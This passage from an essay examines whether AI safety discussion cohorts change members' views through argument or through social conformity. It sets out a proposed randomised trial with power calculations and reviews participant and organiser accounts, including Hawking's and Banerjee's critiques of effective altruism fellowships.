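Dropout would be harder to deal with. In the June 2024 course that Jones reviewed, 67% of participants attended the eighth session, and BlueDot had to break up some cohorts that had become too small. Researchers would have to keep surveying everyone who joined the trial and count them in the group they were randomly assigned to. If they excluded people who left, a facilitator who drove out all the sceptics would appear to have persuaded them. People without a weekly meeting might lose interest first, and paying everyone to complete the surveys would reduce that problem.

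Organisers may object to giving some applicants no cohort. They could offer those applicants a place after the six-month survey, or drop this third group and compare only the two kinds of cohort, which would still measure the effect of a facilitator stating a view.

### How many cohorts it would take

The trial would need the same correction for shared discussions as the Yale experiment. With six members per cohort and an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the correction factor is 1 + 5 × 0.1 = 1.5. Thirty cohorts of six, or 180 members, would therefore provide as much statistical information as 180/1.5 = 120 independent people.

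A trial has 80% power to detect an effect if it would find a statistically significant difference four times out of five when the effect is real. For two equal groups, and the usual 5% threshold for significance, the smallest effect it can detect with that power is about

2.8 × √(2 / independent people per group)

in standard deviations. With 120 people in each group, this is 0.36. Researchers can improve on that by adjusting for starting views. If starting and final views have a correlation of 0.8, starting views explain 0.8² = 64% of the variation in final views. Only 36% remains, and its standard deviation is √0.36 = 0.6 of the original. The smallest detectable effect falls to 0.6 × 0.36, or about 0.22 standard deviations.

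The recalled career estimates in the 2021 survey had a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points. If estimates of AI risk varied as much, the trial could detect a difference of about 9 points without the adjustment, or 6 with it. Reported career likelihood rose by 10.5 points over the whole 2021 course, and a facilitator stating an opinion could well have a smaller effect.

The table shows how the result depends on the assumptions.

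| Cohorts of each kind | Members answering per cohort | Intraclass correlation | Smallest detectable effect | After adjusting for starting views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6 | 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| 30 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| 30 | 6 | 0.2 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| 60 | 6 | 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.15 |

Losing a third of the answers reduces statistical power less than one might expect, because the remaining members of each cohort still provide much of the same information. For the same reason, adding cohorts helps more than making them larger. Thirty cohorts of 12 would include as many people as 60 cohorts of six, but the smallest effect they could detect before adjustment would be 0.30, compared with 0.26.

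The correlation of 0.8 is probably too high for a single question. In the control group of the 2023 Deliberative Poll on generative AI, nearly a third of pairs changed order between the two surveys. If answers followed a normal distribution, that would correspond to a correlation of about 0.57, and the smallest detectable effect would be 0.30 instead of 0.22. Newcomers to AI risk may be even less consistent. Averaging the answers to several questions about each crux would help, because their random variation partly cancels out.

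The trial would need two sets of 30 cohorts, nearly twice as many as AGI Safety Fundamentals ran in summer 2021, plus another 180 participants who only read. A small local group couldn't do this alone, but BlueDot could spread the trial over several rounds, or local groups that use the same curriculum could pool their cohorts. Before the first round began, they would all have to agree on the questions and on what counts as movement toward the facilitator.

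## What participants, facilitators and organisers report

Until someone runs such a trial, the most direct evidence about cohorts comes from people who have been in one. Their accounts can show that a kind of influence occurs, but not how often. Much of the published criticism concerns general effective altruism fellowships, which use the same format but cover several causes. A fellowship may lead someone to choose AI over global health, but people who join an AI safety course have usually made that choice already.

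### What AI safety participants say changed

One participant in the summer 2021 round of AGI Safety Fundamentals had thought deceptive AI was a fancy name for distribution shift, where a system meets conditions that differ from its training. By the end they saw some merit in the idea, though they were still confused. The change sounds like persuasion, because the participant could describe the old view, the new one and what remained unclear.

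Other comments are harder to classify. One participant said the course had changed their view of AI safety from "terminator scenarios" to a real research programme. The organisers saw a benefit in participants seeing people they had met and liked take the risks seriously. Liking someone is not evidence about AI, so this partly resembles what Kelman called identification. But a newcomer who had assumed that no serious person worked on the problem would also learn that some do.

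Not every participant came to share the field's views. One concluded that the AI safety community was too insular and needed more contact with other disciplines. Another thought some of the governance material repeated intuitions without conveying much knowledge. The organisers selected these comments to show a range of views, so their number is weak evidence of how common such criticism was.

Some members held back in discussions because they felt junior, and others because they had no strong opinion or struggled with the language. A facilitator can mistake any of these silences for agreement. If the two most junior members of a cohort keep their doubts to themselves, the others will think the group agrees more than it does.

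In Clifford's *Thread*, a 2023 online discussion among people who had taken the course, one participant wished it had included more counterarguments to the classic case for AI risk. Another had hoped for arguments on both sides of whether AI is an existential risk, but found few, and said the course "didn't change my mind much". Both were commenting on the choice of readings. The second comment suggests that a course may persuade people less by assuming the danger than by arguing for it, since assuming it gives doubters no reason to change their minds.

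A third participant had become much more motivated to work on AI. They thought this was mainly because the course made the problem more concrete, but they found it hard to separate the course's effect from that of recent events.

*Reflections on Lens Academy* (2026) is a participant's account of the six-week course on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The participant, who already believed that AI safety was important, liked having a single book because each discussion built on earlier chapters instead of switching between unrelated perspectives. Using one book probably helps newcomers learn its argument thoroughly, but it also makes it harder to notice what the argument leaves out. The academy's founder replied that the book isn't perfect but makes a relatively compelling introductory case for the risk of an AI takeover. He plans to add other material, especially on the AI safety field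 and what participants could do next, but this may not include arguments against the book.

The course does have a safeguard against conformity. After each reading, members write down what they remember, then answer questions about which claims they doubted and what assumptions they noticed. If they do this before the weekly discussion, they record their doubts before hearing anyone else's views. The author praises this method at length but doesn't name a claim in the book that they came to accept or reject, so the account is better evidence of how the course encourages criticism than of what that criticism changed.

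### Facilitators who lead people to the answer

BlueDot Impact interviewed participants in its June 2024 alignment course about what they valued in the sessions. They liked arguing over statements in pairs, which gave them time to work out a position and test it on someone who disagreed. They also praised facilitators for asking whether AI companies' claims were true, and for "leading them to the right answer".

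The last two are compatible when the question has a known answer. But on a question without one, such as how likely a catastrophe is, leading participants to the answer would mean leading them to the facilitator's opinion. The interviews don't show that this happened, but they suggest that participants might not complain if it did, because being skilfully led to a conclusion feels like good teaching.

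Participants sometimes found that nobody else in the cohort could clear up their confusion, and that the facilitator was the most useful person to ask. A few thought pair discussions worked less well for very technical concepts, since the pair might not know the right answer. Deferring to the facilitator's expertise in these cases seems reasonable.

BlueDot tested people's understanding by asking them to explain reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training AI systems on people's ratings of their answers, about eight weeks after they had studied it. Most gave an accurate but vague explanation. They tended to know that raters can reward answers that are pleasant or merely look right, but few could explain in detail how the ratings change the system. So they had a reason for worrying about the method and weren't just repeating a slogan. But if a facilitator had told them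 that a particular technical fix wouldn't work, most would probably have had to take it on trust.

Some cohorts were hesitant to offer answers. A few people who had switched cohorts felt less connected to their new group and more reluctant to speak, though others who switched felt welcome. The reluctant ones seem to have needed familiarity with a group to feel safe risking a wrong answer. This is slight evidence that closer ties can free members to disagree as well as make them want to fit in.

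The interviewees disagreed about the curriculum, so they had evidently not all absorbed the same view of the course. Equal numbers thought it focused too much on near-term risks and too much on long-term risks, and one person found it too positive about AI while another found it too negative. Complaints from both sides don't prove that a curriculum is balanced, because they also depend on the views people started with. Everyone interviewed had stayed to the end of the discussions. BlueDot invited several people who had dropped out, but none replied.

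### Thanks, but no reply

Hawking (2022), in *Bad Omens in Current Community Building*, describes a friend's experience of an effective altruism fellowship. In the first session, the organisers laid out the basic arguments and invited criticism. When the friend offered some, they thanked him but gave no reply that satisfied him, and they spent later sessions building on the claims he had disputed. He came to believe that the movement pushed people in one direction while appearing to offer them a choice.

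This failed as persuasion. Hawking worries about what happens to a group when people like his friend leave. He imagines two students, Alice and Bob. Alice has met many people with strange, well-rehearsed arguments, and she is unimpressed when the facilitators don't address her objections. Bob feels aimless and wants somebody to tell him what to do, so he is thrilled to be offered important work and a close group of friends. If ten Alices and ten Bobs start a fellowship, and three Alices and six Bobs stay, the share of Alices falls from half to a third. If the next facilitators come from those who stayed, the following group will hear fewer objections from its leaders too.

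Hawking thinks organisers encourage this by judging themselves on how many highly engaged members they produce. One organiser told him that if a series of moves could turn a new undergraduate into an AI safety researcher, they would "kind of want to" play them. He also warns that if people get respect and friendship only for saying that AI safety matters, some will say it for that reason. An organiser who counted such statements would mistake public compliance for success.

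Many commenters recognised the problem but disagreed about its cause. James, from the Global Challenges Project, which supports student groups, doubted that organisers were working hard toward any target. He thought most had a few hours a week and talked to people who already agreed because it took less time and patience. Bob would get more attention than Alice under either explanation, but James's implies that organisers need more time rather than a different target.

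Another commenter questioned Hawking's advice to explain ideas instead of persuading people. The commenter argued that critical people don't mind someone openly trying to convince them, as long as that person can answer their objections. This seems right about open argument, because members can dispute an argument they recognise as persuasion. It is harder for them to dispute a contested claim that a facilitator presents as background.

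A third pointed out that Alice and Bob are invented, and that one could just as easily imagine a sceptic who joins and an aimless student who goes elsewhere. Hawking calls the model speculative. Nobody in the discussion had figures on whether sceptics leave fellowships more often than others.

One person who had led fellowships worried that they, too, had failed to return to members' objections. A former Bible-study leader remembered groups in which discussion was encouraged but never approved of. He sympathised with facilitators, who have to keep to the topic, point out the best answers and make disagreement safe. He suggested two leaders, one to argue for effective altruism and another to run the discussion, who could cut the first one off.

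The Yale moderators had both a case to make and a privileged place in the discussion. If these roles were split between two people, the person arguing could no longer decide when an objection had received enough time. But a cohort of six would then have two leaders, and if both were worried about AI, a lone sceptic would face a larger majority.

### A student president changes his mind twice

In *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, Banerjee (2023) explains why he resigned as president of Columbia University's effective altruism group. Three months after getting involved, he went to a conference in San Francisco and then to a retreat, where nearly everyone he spoke to thought AI safety was the most important problem. He knew he shouldn't change his mind much after any one conversation, but by the end he was convinced. Other members then rewarded him socially for holding this view. Several months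 later, after rereading some well-known criticisms of effective altruism, he decided he had been duped.

His account includes almost every kind of influence: he heard arguments, trusted people who seemed to know more, wanted to belong, and had no time to look for counterarguments. His caution after each conversation was sensible, but hearing the same view repeatedly seems to have overcome it, even though many of the people at the retreat may have picked up that view from the same few sources.

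All of this happened at a retreat, so it is limited evidence about weekly cohorts. Members of a weekly cohort have time between sessions to read replies to arguments they found hard to answer. Participants in intensive courses of five or six days have less of this protection, although they read the arguments as well as hear them.

Banerjee also led a fellowship cohort. In the last week he asked five participants which problem was most pressing. Global health got two votes and climate change got one. The remaining two participants picked AI safety, though they had no background in the subject. He encouraged them to apply for conferences and advanced programmes, and did not follow up with the other three. He now thinks he should have helped the two who chose AI safety examine their reasons. His behaviour could have affected who stayed in the group and what the others learned about which answer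 to give, though it couldn't have caused the answers because it came after them.

One commenter thought two people out of five was weak evidence of groupthink, and suggested checking whether the two could explain their reasons in their own words. Another disagreed that they needed a background in AI, arguing that people don't have to be climate scientists to decide that climate change matters most.

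Banerjee suspects that he overestimates how much facilitators influence people, and that most of those who become highly involved already held similar views. He also ran a retreat for students from four universities, the same kind of event that had changed his own mind. He hoped to convince them, though he didn't quite admit it, and felt afterwards that he had convinced none. The highly involved people he knew generally agreed about AI, except for those who had arrived already committed to animal welfare or with a strong background in biology. This fits the laboratory finding that prior commitment makes people harder to influence.

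### Saying what one should believe

The comments on *University EA Groups Need Fixing* include some of the clearest descriptions of public compliance. One commenter recalled a newcomer from a university group who said they "should" believe that AI safety was the top cause but, when asked what they actually thought, named mental health and seemed guilty about it. Part of the gap may have been a misunderstanding, since "top cause" can mean the best use of the movement's money or of one's own career. But the newcomer had reportedly heard the approved answer from several people and feared being judged for giving a different one.

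A former organiser at another university described an experience almost identical to Banerjee's. They felt sure they could have got funding by lying about prioritising AI, and they left because the group wouldn't engage with criticism. Nobody tested whether funders would have rewarded the lie, but the belief alone gives organisers a reason to pretend they prioritise AI.

An organiser at the University of Waterloo in Canada reported none of these problems in a group that ran projects instead of introductory fellowships and paid nobody. Several people said that senior figures had pressed them to explain their concern about AI, and thought that students and local leaders were more likely to accept agreement without an explanation. If so, an inexperienced facilitator might question a newcomer's views less than an expert would.

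William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, replied that he also felt what seemed like social pressure toward particular beliefs, including high estimates of AI risk. His biggest worry about his own views was that he would hold very different ones in another social environment. He added that leading researchers are often more uncertain than the movement's general mood suggests. Newcomers who defer to that mood may be adopting a consensus that the experts don't share.

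Another organiser, writing about effective altruism groups generally, knows many people who aren't convinced by AI safety but feel obliged to work on it, and who can't explain why without citing someone else. The organiser partly blames introductory fellowships, because the difference in power between facilitator and participant makes real friendship difficult, and suggests regular social events, informal conversations and a shared sense of identity instead. This might reduce deference to the facilitator, but Turner's theory predicts that people who identify more strongly with a group will be more influenced by it, and participants who feel free to contradict a facilitator may still not want to disappoint their friends.

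The head of the Centre for Effective Altruism's university groups team replied to Banerjee that the team puts counterarguments to prospective organisers. The most common reason for turning down a group was that its organisers agreed with the ideas without understanding them or the main arguments around them. A colleague who worked on the online fellowship also replied, and was considering adding survey data on what members of the movement believe and perhaps a reading on deference and groupthink. But the colleague guessed that much of the problem came from how people interact rather than from the curriculum, so new readings wouldn't solve it.

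Organisers also seem to have taken the criticism in Hawking's post seriously. One commenter knew of a recruiting effort that had cited the post internally as a description of what to avoid, and another had asked for something like it in a handbook for student groups. But nobody reported whether facilitators then spent more time on objections.

### Why testimony misleads in both directions

People often conform without noticing, as Asch's students did. After eight weeks of discussion, a cohort member can remember an argument that impressed them, but probably not the small effect of seeing four people nod at it. Satisfied participants are therefore likely to give the arguments too much credit for the change in their views. Someone who used to run Yale's effective altruism fellowship wrote that nearly everyone they knew who had been involved long enough to lead a group eventually realised the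 community had shaped their beliefs in ways that were hard to understand.

People who later reject a belief can make the opposite mistake and overstate how much social pressure led them to it. Once Banerjee thought that his confidence in AI safety had been unjustified, social pressure was a natural way to explain it, and he may have left out some of the arguments that had persuaded him. His second change of mind also followed persuasive texts, in this case published criticisms, yet he describes it as sobering up. Someone who had moved from scepticism to worry might tell the reverse story, attributing their earlier view to pressure from sceptical friends and saying that they began to think for themselves during the course.

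Critics also choose whether to write, so the number of critical posts is a poor guide to how common the problem is. In a course of 1,000 people, three critical posts could mean that 30 felt pressured and one in ten of them wrote about it, or that 300 felt pressured and one in a hundred wrote. Most people who leave never explain why, and Hawking notes that they may give organisers who ask a vague answer to end the conversation. He suggests offering pizza to people who left a fellowship in exchange for feedback, which would reach some who would never write a post.

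Interviewers would also get better testimony by asking about particular events than by asking members whether they felt influenced. They could ask about the last objection someone raised in a session, what the facilitator said, and whether the group returned to it. Members can report these events more reliably than the causes of their own beliefs, and others who were there can confirm or correct their accounts.
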